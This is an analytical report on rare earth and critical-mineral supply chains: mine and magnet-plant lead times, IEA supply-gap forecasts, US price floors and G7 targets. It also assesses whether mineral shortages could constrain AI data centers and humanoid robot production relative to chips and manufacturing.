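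Companies also have a legal way around the April licenses, which cover magnets and materials but generally not finished products. A robot maker that can't import a magnet may still be able to buy a complete Chinese motor with the magnet inside. This keeps its factory running but moves more of the work to China. The October rules would also restrict these motors if China brought them into force.

Stockpiles make export licensing a weaker threat because much of its power comes from delay. A factory with a year's supply of magnets could wait out a nine-week review. Few companies held that much in 2025, partly because magnets had always arrived on time and partly because a new motor design can make old magnets useless.

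New suppliers could permanently weaken China's leverage, but they are slow to arrive. In January 2026, analysts told S&P Global that no notable new supply of heavy rare earths was due before 2027. China could hurt these suppliers by relaxing its controls, since prices outside China would fall before the new plants had paid off their debts. Molycorp reopened Mountain Pass when rare earths were expensive and went bankrupt in 2015 after prices collapsed. One analyst told S&P Global in May 2026 that looser Chinese export controls would not stop current projects, as long as governments keep guaranteeing minimum prices and covering the extra costs.

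## How fast can new mines, refineries and magnet plants be built?

New mines have recently taken about 18 years from discovery to production, but construction usually takes only two or three of those years. A magnet plant can open about three years after a company announces it. Outside China, however, companies plan to mine nearly three times as much magnet metal by 2035 as magnet plants there could use. The shortage of magnet plants therefore has more to do with costs, equipment and customers than with building time.

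### What the 18 years measure

*From 6 years to 18 years* (Manalo, S&P Global, 2025) found that mines that opened from 2020 to 2024 took an average of 17.8 years to go from discovery to production. The more widely quoted figure of 17.9 years comes from Manalo's 2024 S&P Global study of gold, copper, nickel and lithium mines that opened from 2020 to 2023.

*Mine development times* (Bonakdarpour, Hoffman and Rajan, 2024) gives the average length of each stage for a larger group of 127 mines that opened between 2002 and 2023.

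| Stage (years) | All mines | Copper | Nickel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery, exploration and studies | 11.9 | 12.4 | 11.0 |
| Wait for a decision to build | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Construction | 2.3 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| Total | 15.7 | 16.2 | 17.5 |

The table has no separate rows for permits and financing because they overlap with the first two stages. Permits can take seven to ten years in the United States, compared with about two in Canada and Australia, according to Manalo's 2023 article on the same mines. The total time for individual mines ranged from six to 32 years.

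These averages are a poor guide to how quickly a company could open a deposit that geologists have already explored. They count all the years since discovery, including those with little demand for the metal. Geologists found one lithium deposit in Nevada in 1978, decades before carmakers needed much lithium. For a company that already has its studies, permits and funding, most of the remaining wait is the two to four years of construction.

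The claim that mines now take five times as long as in the 1990s is also misleading. It comes from *From Discovery to Delay* (Manalo, 2026), which counts only mines discovered since 1990. Under that rule, a mine that opened in 1999 could have taken at most nine years, while one that opened in 2024 could have taken 34. The claim also compares mines that opened in the 1990s with 29 projects that have not opened yet, which average nearly 30 years. The 203 working mines in the study averaged 14 years. Lead times have probably grown, though. Manalo's 2024 study, which includes older discoveries, found an average of 12.7 years for mines that opened from 2005 to 2009.

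Counting unopened mines changes the average even more for the United States. The three American mines among the 127 took 13 years on average. Adding ten that had not opened raised the average to almost 29 years, the second longest in the world. The 13-year figure leaves out projects that got stuck, while the 29-year figure is based mostly on them. Bonakdarpour and colleagues had support from the National Mining Association, whose members would benefit from faster permits, but say the association did not influence their conclusions.

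The Resolution copper project in Arizona is one of the stalled projects. Geologists discovered the deposit in 1995, and production may not start until the mid-2030s. Native American tribes consider the site sacred. In March 2026 the project passed its main federal environmental review and a court let it acquire the land, but it still needs state permits for air, water and waste. The ore is about a kilometer underground, so construction will take longer than usual.

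Approving a mine faster doesn't always mean it opens sooner. Ecuador approved the Loma Larga gold mine in June 2025, and farmers and Indigenous groups protested because the site is near an important water source. The government revoked the license four months later.

### Expansions, refineries and magnet plants

Expanding a working mine avoids the search for a deposit, and the roads, power lines and mill are already there. The S&P Global studies left out some new mines that share an older mine's facilities, so they miss some of the fastest additions to supply. But *Acid test* reports that the cost of adding a tonne of capacity at an existing copper mine has risen 65% since 2020, to about what it used to cost at a new mine.

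New rare earth mines take about eight years on average, according to the IEA. The IEA doesn't say when it starts counting, but the figure is for newly announced projects, so it probably excludes most of the exploration. Some projects take far longer. Nolans in Australia, a combined mine and refinery, took nearly two decades just to reach an investment decision.

Refineries can also be slow to build. Australia agreed in 2022 to lend the mining company Iluka A$1.25 billion for a rare earth refinery at Eneabba, and later raised the loan to A$1.65 billion. The IEA still listed it as a planned project in April 2026.

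Magnet plants are the quickest to build. MP Materials announced a large American magnet plant called 10X in July 2025 and plans to open it in 2028. But a company opening a new plant also has to convince customers that its magnets work. MP broke ground on its first magnet plant, in Texas, in 2022 and began production there in 2025. It did not expect to start shipping approved magnets to General Motors until the last quarter of 2026 (Griffin, 2026, *What MP Materials (MP) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*).

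Equipment causes further delays. The IEA reports that machines for making rare earth metal, alloys and magnets can cost 5 to 12 times as much outside China and often take 2 to 3 times as long to arrive. Only one company outside China supplies the equipment for grain-boundary diffusion, the process that reduces a magnet's need for dysprosium. Patents and lawsuits also make the process harder for newcomers to adopt.

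### What a supply gap means

The IEA's supply gap is the amount of newly mined metal the world will need under current policies minus the output the IEA expects from existing and announced mines.

| Metal | Gap in 2035, forecast in 2025 | Gap in 2035, forecast in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | 30% | about 25% |
| Lithium | 40% | smaller than before |
| Cobalt | just over 15% | over 25% |

A 25% gap doesn't mean that a quarter of buyers will get nothing. As a metal becomes scarce its price rises, so mining companies produce more, scrap dealers collect more and manufacturers use less. The gap is better read as a sign of how far the price might have to rise. If *g* is the gap as a share of demand and *ε* measures how strongly supply and demand together respond to price, the price has to multiply by:

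(1/(1 − *g*))^(1/*ε*)

If a 1% price rise lowers the ratio of demand to supply by 1% (*ε* = 1), a 25% shortfall raises the price by a third. If it lowers the ratio by only 0.5%, the price rises by 78%, and at 0.25% the price more than triples. Over a few months *ε* is small because mines can't expand and factories can't redesign their products. Over ten years it is much larger, so a gap forecast for 2035 is less alarming than the same gap next year.

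The method also tends to exaggerate gaps in later years, because some of the mines that will open by 2035 have not yet been announced. This matters most for metals whose producers can expand quickly.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2021 the IEA warned that mines already operating or under construction would supply only about half of the lithium and cobalt the world would need in 2030 if it met its climate goals. Lithium prices rose about eightfold in 2021–22. The high prices led companies to open and expand mines, and prices then fell by more than 80%. Cobalt prices also slumped, even though demand was growing.

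The gluts show that a forecast gap is weak evidence of a shortage in the next few years. Mining companies responded to high prices faster than many people expected, and carmakers switched to batteries without cobalt. The gluts don't strictly disprove the 2021 warning, which was about 2030 and a faster energy transition.

Gluts are also temporary. Lithium prices more than doubled in the recovery of 2025 and early 2026 as demand for energy storage grew, according to The Tribune's *Critical mineral concerns shift from meeting demand to securing supply chains*. Low prices discourage the investment that would prevent the next shortage. Total investment in critical minerals fell by 9% in 2025.

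By contrast, the IEA raised its estimate of the cobalt gap because Congo introduced export quotas, so the forecast depends largely on a policy that Congo could reverse. The quotas also give battery makers another reason to avoid cobalt, which could shrink the gap by reducing demand.

The copper forecast deserves more weight because copper mines are slow to open and good new deposits are rare. Only 5% of the copper deposits found in the past 35 years were discovered in the last ten, and the average ore contains 40% less copper than in 1991. S&P Global expects a shortfall of 10 million tonnes in 2040 without a major expansion of supply. That is about 24% of its forecast demand, close to the IEA's figure for 2035.

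Even so, the IEA's copper gap shrank by about five percentage points in a single year. Congo and Zambia together added almost 650,000 tonnes to expected output in 2035, mainly through expansions. But the world lost 1.5 million tonnes of copper in 2025 to accidents and other disruptions at existing mines, about three times what Kpler expects new data centers to use in 2026.

Building more copper smelters wouldn't increase the copper supply much. Mining companies normally pay smelters a fee to process their concentrate, but the benchmark fee for 2026 is zero because there are too many smelters for the available concentrate. Smelters outside China run at less than 70% of capacity. Producing more copper therefore requires more mines, while the rare earth industry outside China mostly needs more capacity in the stages after mining.

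### Too many rare earth mines, too few magnet plants

By 2035 the world outside China will need about 60,000 tonnes of magnet rare earths a year, up from 40,000 today, according to the IEA. The table compares that demand with the output expected from existing and announced projects outside China, measured by the weight of the four magnet metals.

| Stage | Output in 2035 | Share of expected mine output | Share of demand outside China |
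|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | about 50,000 t | 100% | about 83% |
| Refining | under 40,000 t | about two-thirds | under 67% |
| Metals, alloys and magnets | about 18,000 t | about one-third | about 30% |

The IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026) gives the two-thirds and one-third figures, which compare later stages with mining and don't directly measure demand. Another set of IEA figures looks worse, at about 50% of 2035 demand for mining, 25% for refining and under 20% for magnets, but it counts only today's producers and their planned expansions. All three sets of figures are consistent.

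The 18,000 tonnes of metal would make about 57,000 tonnes of magnets. If companies build 6.5 million humanoids in 2035, as Goldman Sachs forecasts, those robots would need about 21,000 tonnes of magnets, or 37% of that output. The actual share would be lower because Chinese factories would build many of the robots and can buy Chinese magnets.

Some announced plants will probably produce less than their owners say. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *MP Materials deal marks a significant shift in US rare earths policy* puts the 10X plant's capacity at 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year, but the IEA appears to expect only 4,900 tonnes from it in 2035.

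S&P Global's *NdPr Market Report* (2026) makes a similar adjustment for refineries. It leaves out Chinese-owned plants and forecasts that the others will produce far less than their announced capacity, because new refineries take time to reach full output and may not get enough concentrate.

| Thousand tonnes of NdPr oxide, outside China | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced refining capacity | 24 | 58 | 64 |
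| Expected production | 12 | 27 | 46 |
| Demand | 44 | 52 | 62 |
| Shortfall | 32 | 25 | 16 |

These refineries would almost quadruple their output in four years, which is a lot to expect given the industry's record of delays. Even if they manage it, they may struggle to find customers. The demand row measures the NdPr in finished products, many of which contain magnets made in China. Companies in China buy about 86% of the world's NdPr, so companies elsewhere bought only about 15,000 tonnes in 2025.

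The 46,000 tonnes of oxide expected in 2030 would contain about 39,000 tonnes of metal. That is more than twice what all the magnet plants in the IEA's forecast would use in 2035. Without more magnet plants, much of that metal would go to magnet makers in China.

The IEA estimates that meeting all demand outside China would take about $60 billion of investment over ten years. Refining needs about $30 billion of this and magnet making $21 billion. Mining, where companies have put most of their effort, needs only the remaining $9 billion or so.

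### Testing the American price floor

A price floor guarantees a producer a minimum price. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense agreed to guarantee MP Materials $110 per kilogram of NdPr for ten years. When the market price is *P* and the guarantee covers *Q* kilograms, the government owes:

(110 − *P*) × *Q*, or nothing if *P* is above 110

NdPr oxide cost about $74 a kilogram in December 2025. At that price, the subsidy is $36 a kilogram, or $36 million for every 1,000 tonnes. By mid-2026 the price had reached $120, and at that level the government owes nothing. The government can also share in the gains when prices are high, according to Magnetics Magazine's *MP Materials Announces Transformational Public-Private Partnership with the Department of Defense*. The guarantee also covers NdPr that MP stockpiles, so the company doesn't have to sell immediately to collect the subsidy.

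The floor looks generous, because S&P Global estimates that a price of $75 to $80 a kilogram would support more than 90% of the production it expects outside China in 2028, including a return on investment. At the December price, an $80 floor would have cost $6 a kilogram, a sixth as much as the actual floor. But S&P Global's estimate assumes that projects open on time and run as planned, which new rare earth plants often fail to do. MP also has to build an industry that barely exists in the United States, and a lower floor might not have persuaded it or its lenders to try.

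Early results are encouraging but hard to interpret. MP made an unexpected adjusted profit in the third quarter of 2026 (Lazenby, 2026, *MP Materials posts surprise adjusted profit*). Its revenue and price-guarantee income together rose 23.6% to $155.8 million, but the combined figure doesn't show how much came from customers and how much from taxpayers.

A price floor also exposes the government to decisions made in China. Most rare earth reference prices come from Chinese agencies that track a small market. If a contract uses one of those prices and China floods the market, the subsidy rises. If Chinese prices are low but American buyers pay more, a badly written contract could require the government to compensate a producer for a loss it never suffered.

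Grants can attract investors at a lower cost than price support. For a typical rare earth refinery outside China, the IEA estimates that price support raises the yearly return by 2.4 percentage points and costs the government about $18 million a year, while a cash grant raises it by 1.3 points and costs $3.5 million a year. Each point costs about $7.5 million a year with price support and $2.7 million with a grant. However, a grant does little to help a finished plant survive a price collapse like the one that bankrupted Molycorp.

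Governments could instead require manufacturers to buy some of their magnets from outside China. Paying $110 a kilogram for NdPr oxide instead of $74 would add only about $39 to the cost of a typical humanoid. If the rule applied to every company, none could undercut the others by buying only cheaper Chinese magnets. But if it took effect before the new plants opened, it would create another shortage.

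### Stockpiles and alliances

Stockpiles can help while companies build new plants. The IEA estimates that a year's supply of the rare earth materials and magnets that other countries import from China would cost a little over $2.5 billion to buy. Holding that stockpile would cost about $200 million a year, nearly all of it for the magnets.

What a country should stockpile depends on what it can make. Rare earth oxide is of little use in an emergency to a country without magnet plants, unless an ally agrees to process it. Finished magnets are useful immediately, but only in the motors they were made for, so the IEA suggests that manufacturers hold those stocks themselves.

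In June 2026 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, set a 2030 target of getting less than 60% of the group's imports of rare earths and permanent magnets from any single supplier outside the G7 and its partners. If that supplier is China, more than 40% of the G7's imported magnets would have to come from elsewhere.

The magnet target looks very hard to meet. Magnet plants outside China can currently meet only about 14% of demand outside China, and all the announced projects would raise that to only about 30% by 2035. The G7 countries could come closer to the target than these figures suggest if they bought most of the output. The target also counts only imports, so magnets that a country makes domestically don't directly help it meet the target.

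The European Union is partly trying to keep old magnets in Europe. Between 2028 and 2032, its Critical Raw Materials Act will phase in minimum amounts of recycled material and labels showing rare earth content. The European Commission also plans to restrict exports of magnet scrap. These measures could help recyclers, but they won't provide much metal by 2030.

### What Japan achieved after 2010

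Japan has spent longer than any other country trying to depend less on Chinese rare earths. After the 2010 dispute with China, it supported the Australian company Lynas, which mines ore in Western Australia and refines it in Malaysia. Japanese companies turn some of the metal into magnets. The IEA puts one government-backed investment in Lynas at about A$200 million, an eighth of what Australia is lending Iluka for a single refinery. Japan's total spending was much higher, because it also paid for research into using less rare earth, built stockpiles and invested in other mines, including $17 million for a 40% stake in a heavy rare earth project in Namibia.

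China's share of Japan's rare earth imports is usually said to have fallen from around 90% to 60% since 2010, while Japan's total demand fell by 30%. If both figures are right, Japan's purchases from China fell by roughly half. Lynas now runs one of the two largest rare earth refineries outside China and plans to add 17,200 tonnes a year of capacity in Malaysia, the largest expansion of an existing refinery on the IEA's list.

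Other countries would find it hard to copy this quickly. Japan already had magnet makers such as Shin-Etsu, TDK and Proterial, so it mainly needed new sources of metal. The United States and most of Europe have to rebuild magnet making as well.

Japan's success was also mostly in light rare earths. When China tightened its export controls in 2026, more than 15 years after the first dispute, Japan still had no replacement for most of its Chinese dysprosium.

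## Could mineral supply slow AI and robotics, or decide who leads?

Minerals are unlikely to limit AI data centers much in the next five years unless a government cuts off shipments. Memory chips, grid connections and transformers are harder to get. Robots could face a real shortage in the 2030s. If companies built 100,000 humanoids in 2026 and doubled output every year, they would need a tenth of the NdPr (neodymium-praseodymium, used in magnets) the world now buys each year by about 2033, and all of it by about 2036. A cutoff would hurt American robot makers far more than Chinese ones. But China's lead in humanoids depends on more than magnets, and China has far less computing power than the United States.

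### What limits computing

An AI chip consists mainly of a logic die that does the calculations, stacks of fast memory, and advanced packaging that joins them closely. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's supply of this memory and packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies.

Those shares help show where a chip designer can get more supply by outbidding companies that make other products. It can do this for logic dies, but AI companies already buy nearly all the memory and packaging, so getting more of those requires new capacity.

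Packaging was the first major bottleneck for AI chips, in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. By mid-2026, memory had become the tightest limit. Cortex Advisory's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* cites a projection that TSMC's packaging shortfall would shrink from about 20% to 10% during the year. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% to 63% between early 2024 and late 2025, though part of that increase may reflect newer chips that carry more memory.

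Researchers disagree about how much electricity limits AI. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* calls it the main bottleneck, and attributes this to the queue for grid connections rather than a lack of energy. The median wait to connect an American power plant rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months by 2023. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* describes power as less of a bottleneck than most people think.

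Orders for on-site power plants support Epoch AI's view. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts 75 gigawatts of firm orders for equipment to power AI data centers without waiting for the grid, including about 20 gigawatts ordered in the second quarter of 2026. By comparison, all the world's AI data centers had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis warns that many things can still go wrong between an order and a working plant. Still, a company with enough money can at least try to avoid waiting for a grid connection, while it has no similar way to avoid the wait for memory chips.

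| Limit, tightest first | Evidence | Way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and packaging | AI companies already buy over 90% | build more factories |
| Grid connections | 55-month median wait for US power plants | on-site power |
| Electrical equipment | two to three years' wait for transformers | order early and pay more |
| Power generation | 75 GW of on-site equipment on order | gas, solar, batteries |
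| Minerals | about 4% of copper demand | outbid other buyers |

The order of the three middle rows is uncertain, partly because on-site power also needs electrical equipment.

Money could become another limit. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and their share has been growing. If their use grew a third faster than the total each year, they would use about 80% of the total within five years. After that, their use could grow only about as fast as chip production. Companies already spend close to $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centers, and keeping up fourfold yearly growth would mean more than doubling that spending every year.

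### High prices and missing shipments

Even if the price of copper tripled, a one-gigawatt AI campus would cost only about 2% more. Waiting for the price to fall could easily cost more. If investors have already put in most of the campus's $50 billion cost and want a 10% yearly return, each month of delay costs them about $420 million. The campus contains $470 million worth of copper, so the owner would rather pay double for it than wait much more than a month.

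Paying more works only if someone is willing and able to sell. If a government blocks shipments, a missing $2 magnet can stop a robot factory just as a missing $2,000 gearbox can.

So far, mineral disruptions haven't visibly slowed AI computing. China banned most sales of gallium to American buyers in December 2024, yet the computing power companies add each quarter has kept growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. This is weak evidence of what a wider cutoff would do, because most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, which the ban didn't cover. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data center construction but probably wouldn't derail it.

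China's suspended October 2025 rules are a more serious threat because they would let officials review exports of controlled materials to advanced chip factories. Refusals could worsen the existing chip shortage, and data center owners couldn't solve that by paying more for copper.

### When robots would run short of magnets

The world bought about 87,000 tonnes of NdPr in 2024. At 0.92 kg per humanoid, that is enough for 95 million a year if nobody else bought NdPr. Heavy rare earths would run out slightly earlier, at about 82 million a year.

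The time until robots need a share *F* of supply depends on five things: the world's NdPr sales (*S*), the metal in each robot (*m*), the number of robots in the first year (*R*), the yearly growth in robot production (*g*) and the yearly growth in metal supply (*h*):

years = ln(*FS*/(*mR*)) / ln((1 + *g*)/(1 + *h*))

The table starts from 100,000 robots in 2026. The last column assumes supply grows by 5% a year, close to the IEA's projected growth in magnet metal demand to 2030.

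| Growth in robot production | Years to a tenth of 2024 sales | Years to all of 2024 sales | Years to all of a growing supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% a year | 11 | 17 | 19 |
| Doubling every year | 6.6 | 9.9 | 10.6 |
| Tripling every year | 4.1 | 6.2 | 6.5 |
| Doubling every six months | 3.3 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

The dates depend most on how fast robot production grows. If production doubles every year, halving the NdPr in each robot delays them by only one year. The starting number is probably too high, judging by shipments so far in 2026, but starting from 55,000 would delay the dates by less than a year. If production grew by 50% a year instead of doubling, it would take seven more years for robots to need all of 2024's supply.

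Fast growth also gives mining companies little warning. If production doubles every year, robots go from using a tenth of the supply to needing all of it in 3.3 years. New rare earth mines take about eight years to develop on average. Work on a mine due to open in 2036 would have to start in 2028, when robots would still use less than half a percent of the world's NdPr. Few investors would fund it based on robot demand alone. Magnet plants take about three years to build, so their builders could wait longer before deciding.

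In S&P Global's February 2026 report, Chris Berry, who runs the advisory firm House Mountain Partners, says current output of rare earths, copper, nickel and lithium falls short of what robots and competing industries will need. The report warns of significant delays in the 2030s. S&P Global's Nick Trickett is more optimistic because so much private and government money is now available for new supply.

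### Gears may run out before magnets

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that humanoid production has been doubling every six months. They don't trust this trend, because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. They also compare the number of each part in a robot with the number made worldwide, but their component tables leave out magnets.

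The precision gearboxes in a robot's joints would run short first. The world makes about 3 million suitable planetary gearboxes a year, and a typical humanoid needs six, so current output is enough for 500,000 robots a year. Existing supplies of servo motors would be enough for about 4.5 million. Both estimates assume that no other industry buys these parts.

Denain and Rivière imagine that robots suddenly become very useful at the end of 2027. They think factories could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million if gearbox production expands aggressively. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Building 15 million robots would take about 16% of the NdPr sold in 2024. Magnet supply would be tight, especially outside China, but gears and factories would probably limit production through 2030.

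The two shortages can make each other worse. A robot maker can save magnets by using higher gear ratios, but that means buying more of the precision gears that Denain and Rivière consider scarcest. (Alden doesn't think gears limit Western companies, so this is less of a problem if he is right.)

Makers of useful robots would also outbid other magnet buyers. A humanoid that replaced $30-an-hour workers around the clock would do about $260,000 worth of work a year, so a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks. If its $90 worth of rare earths cost a hundred times as much, it would still pay for itself in under eight weeks. Carmakers would be the first to switch to motors without magnets because they have better alternatives. Alden expects scarce magnets to go to the industries that can least do without them.

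### Could the whole economy double every year?

Some researchers think advanced AI could cause an "industrial explosion", in which robots build factories that build more robots. Binder (2026), a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. He assumes for this estimate that AI can do all human work, which he says current systems are not close to doing.

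The estimate comes from US government data on purchases among about 400 industries and how much equipment they own. In *The AI industrial explosion* (2026), Binder calculates how fast those industries could grow if they reinvested everything they made. After allowing for construction time, harder mining and the cost of robots and computers, Binder estimates that output would double in 1.2 years if factories ran at the pace of a national emergency. Today's economy would take several years to reach that speed.

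Minerals hardly change the result. Binder assumes that the cost of mining a tonne of metal is inversely proportional to the ore's grade, because halving the grade doubles the rock that miners have to process. The ore in today's copper mines averages about 0.5% copper. An economy five times as large would mine 0.25% ore at twice the cost per tonne of metal, and one ten times as large would pay about 3.3 times as much. Below about 0.1%, copper atoms are locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting them could take hundreds of times as much energy.

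Higher mining costs would lengthen each of the first several doublings by only about a week. Mining is around 1% of US output, so even a large rise in its costs is small compared with the whole economy. Binder thinks oil is the only resource that would run short. Arndt and Philibert (2025) similarly find that copper reserves and resources are large enough under ordinary growth, with only a small fall in ore grade.

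Dysprosium has the tightest supply of the rare earths. To get enough for five to ten times as many magnets as today, miners would have to extract far more of the other rare earths than anyone wants, and stockpile or discard the surplus. Binder estimates that the rare earths mined would weigh 50 to 100 times as much as the dysprosium. A typical humanoid contains 57 g of dysprosium, so each would require mining about 3 to 6 kg of rare earths, which sounds wasteful but affordable.

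The weak point in this argument is the step from cost to quantity. Binder's tables combine many products into each industry and measure them in dollars, so they can't show a shortage of one particular magnet or metal. His calculation of the transition is coarser still, using 71 industries. Readers made the same objection about advanced chips, which could delay growth even though they are a modest share of cost. Binder replied that an economy can make up for long lead times by expanding slow industries in advance.

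That reply works once growth is under way and everyone expects it to continue, but it is weaker at the start. If the economy doubles every year and a mine takes three years to build, the owner has to design it for an economy eight times as large as the one funding its construction.

### How fast do others think robots could scale?

Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, estimated in 2025 how fast an automated economy could grow. Binder says his one-year doubling time is in line with their estimate. In a later Forethought podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss doubling times as short as a week. They describe three stages: AI directs human workers, then machines copy themselves, and finally factories build products atom by atom. The shortest doubling times depend on technology that nobody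 has built yet, so data on today's mines are little help in assessing them.

In *How quickly could robots scale up?* (January 2025), the writer Benjamin Todd gives a more concrete estimate, starting with the 90 million cars the world makes each year. At 1,500 kg each, they weigh 135 billion kg. If car factories could turn half that weight into 80 kg robots, they could make nearly a billion a year, and might reach that rate in under five years. Without car factories, going from 10,000 robots to a billion would take 17 years of yearly doubling.

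Todd's calculation treats all car parts alike, but converting car plants would not supply enough magnets. The drive motors in all the electric cars sold in 2025 contained about 30,000 tonnes of magnets, enough for 9 million humanoids. A billion would need more than a hundred times as much. Converted plants could supply the frames and assembly lines, but the magnet industry would still have to grow at least tenfold. Todd acknowledges that some other input could be the bottleneck.

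Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion 2 to 10 times as fast as human managers have ever achieved. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *How quickly could robots scale up?* goes further and guesses that production would reach a billion robots a year within about a year of superintelligence, but doesn't mention any calculation for magnets in the reply.

Sceptics point out that physical projects have taken years even with unlimited money. *Counting Atoms*, written by the head of a manufacturing company, cites the Manhattan Project, which took three years although the US government could seize land by telephone. It estimates that most of AI's physical bottlenecks, including copper mines on existing sites, would take at least three to five years to clear. If robot production doubled every year, it would grow 8-fold to 32-fold in that time, so existing mines and plants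 would have to supply the early growth.

Working technology can also spread slowly for business reasons. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* describes a company whose robots worked well but still weren't everywhere six years later, perhaps because of repairs, reliability and thin profits. The same speaker expects Waymo, the driverless taxi company, to take years to scale up.

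Someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* notes that almost nobody has estimated how long a given AI would need to develop real-world technology, or what resources it would take.

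### Could AI speed up mining?

AI could help most at the start of a mining project. On average, discovery, exploration and studies took about 12 of the 16 years between finding a deposit and opening a mine. If AI halved that stage, the total would fall to about ten years. Even if AI made it instant, waiting for a decision and building the mine would still take almost four years.

AI mineral exploration has produced limited results so far. The best-known company is KoBold Metals, an American startup that uses AI to choose where to drill. Its main project is Mingomba, a rich copper deposit in Zambia. Earlier owners had found copper there before KoBold invested in 2022, so the project is weak evidence that AI can find deposits people have missed. It may show that AI can help geologists map a known deposit with fewer drill holes.

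Permits are harder to speed up. AI can draft an environmental study much faster than a team of consultants, but the study still requires measurements from the site, sometimes over several seasons. AI also can't resolve local opposition to a mine, which was the obstacle at Loma Larga in Ecuador.

Chemistry looks more promising because researchers can run many experiments without opening a mine. An extractant that separated neodymium from praseodymium with a separation factor of 2 instead of 1.5 would cut the number of tanks needed under ideal conditions from 26 to 15. AI could also help fill the data gaps that make new refineries hard to design, though a company would still have to test the process in a real plant for months.

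Robots could eventually do much of the digging and construction. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could build factories and other structures in three to six months. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days with human workers. Mines take longer because workers must remove huge amounts of rock before reaching the ore. a16z's *Copper One* promotes what it calls the world's only "autonomy-first" mine and refinery, but a16z is an investor, and one project is little evidence of how quickly older mines could be automated.

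### What a cutoff would do to each side

If China stopped exporting magnets and heavy rare earths, the first large losses outside China would be in car production. Humanoid robot production is now so small that magnet makers elsewhere could easily supply it once they had made the right shapes. Tesla's target of a million Optimus robots would need about 3,250 tonnes of magnets, or 18% of the roughly 18,000 tonnes that plants outside China produce each year. Unless Tesla used magnets without dysprosium, the robots would also need about 57 tonnes of it, which is very hard to find outside China.

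Chinese robot makers would still be able to get magnets and might pay less for them, since exporters would have more to sell at home. Chinese magnet makers would lose foreign customers, some of them permanently. China is also vulnerable to mine disruptions, because it buys much of its heavy rare earth ore from Myanmar and most of its cobalt from Congo. The United States has little control over either supply.

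Cutting off chips would have the opposite effect. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

Magnets explain only part of China's lead in robots. Chinese companies made at least 95% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, when the whole industry needed very little NdPr. Denain and Rivière report that a factory can take as little as six to nine months to build in China, compared with two years or more in most Western countries. Suppliers, assemblers and customers are also close together in China. If production doubled every year, opening a factory 15 months earlier would put a company about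 2.4 times ahead in output, even if both companies had enough magnets. Western companies could narrow the gap by converting car plants, which takes six to ten months.

### How long could China's advantage last?

The case for a lasting advantage is strongest for magnets and heavy rare earths. Existing and announced plants outside China would meet only about 30% of demand there in 2035. Alden warns that tighter Chinese controls could concentrate robot and electric car production in China, because companies elsewhere could grow only as fast as their own suppliers. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian countries could achieve industrial dominance even if they lose the race to human-level AI.

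There are also good reasons to expect the advantage to fade. Magnet plants take about three years to open, Japanese companies already make magnets without heavy rare earths, and high prices attract new mines. Brazil's Serra Verde mine has produced all four magnet rare earths since 2024 and aims to reach 6,400 tonnes of mixed oxides a year by the end of 2027. Alden calls the mine the only significant source of heavy rare earths outside Asia. But those oxides still need to be separated, and Western refineries have little capacity to do it.

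The evidence suggests that China's power to cause a sudden stoppage will weaken before its cost advantage does. A robot maker with a year's stock of magnets and one reliable supplier outside China would be much safer from a cutoff, even if China still made most of the world's magnets. But if robot production doubled or tripled every year, stocks would run out sooner and China's leverage could grow again.

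People who think chips matter more expect AI to decide which country leads. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts a modest American lead even if the United States enforces its chip controls poorly. It assumes that China has 15% of the world's AI computing power and puts 10% of the world total into one national project, while the leading American company has 15 to 20%. Epoch AI's newer estimate puts China's total share at only about 10%, which strengthens the case for an American lead in AI. But if AI becomes good at physical work, the country with more factories and magnets could build more of the robots that use it.

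Over the next five years, mineral supply will probably matter less than chips for AI and less than Chinese manufacturing for robots. Magnets add to China's manufacturing advantage, but more magnets alone wouldn't be enough for the United States to catch up.

### Chip controls, military robots and agreements to slow AI

The AI Futures forecast implies that chip controls help preserve an American lead, though it doesn't depend on strict enforcement. But relying on these controls is risky, because as long as American factories need Chinese magnets, China can trade magnets for access to chips. It did so in 2025, when the United States let Nvidia resume sales of the H20.

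Minerals could matter more for military robots. Binder argues that an automated economy could outproduce its rivals in every kind of weapon, and that if output doubled every year, a two-year lead would mean four times the production. Companies outside China would have to divide a small supply of magnets among weapons, cars and robots. Armed forces can usually pay the most, so a shortage would probably hit civilian robots first.

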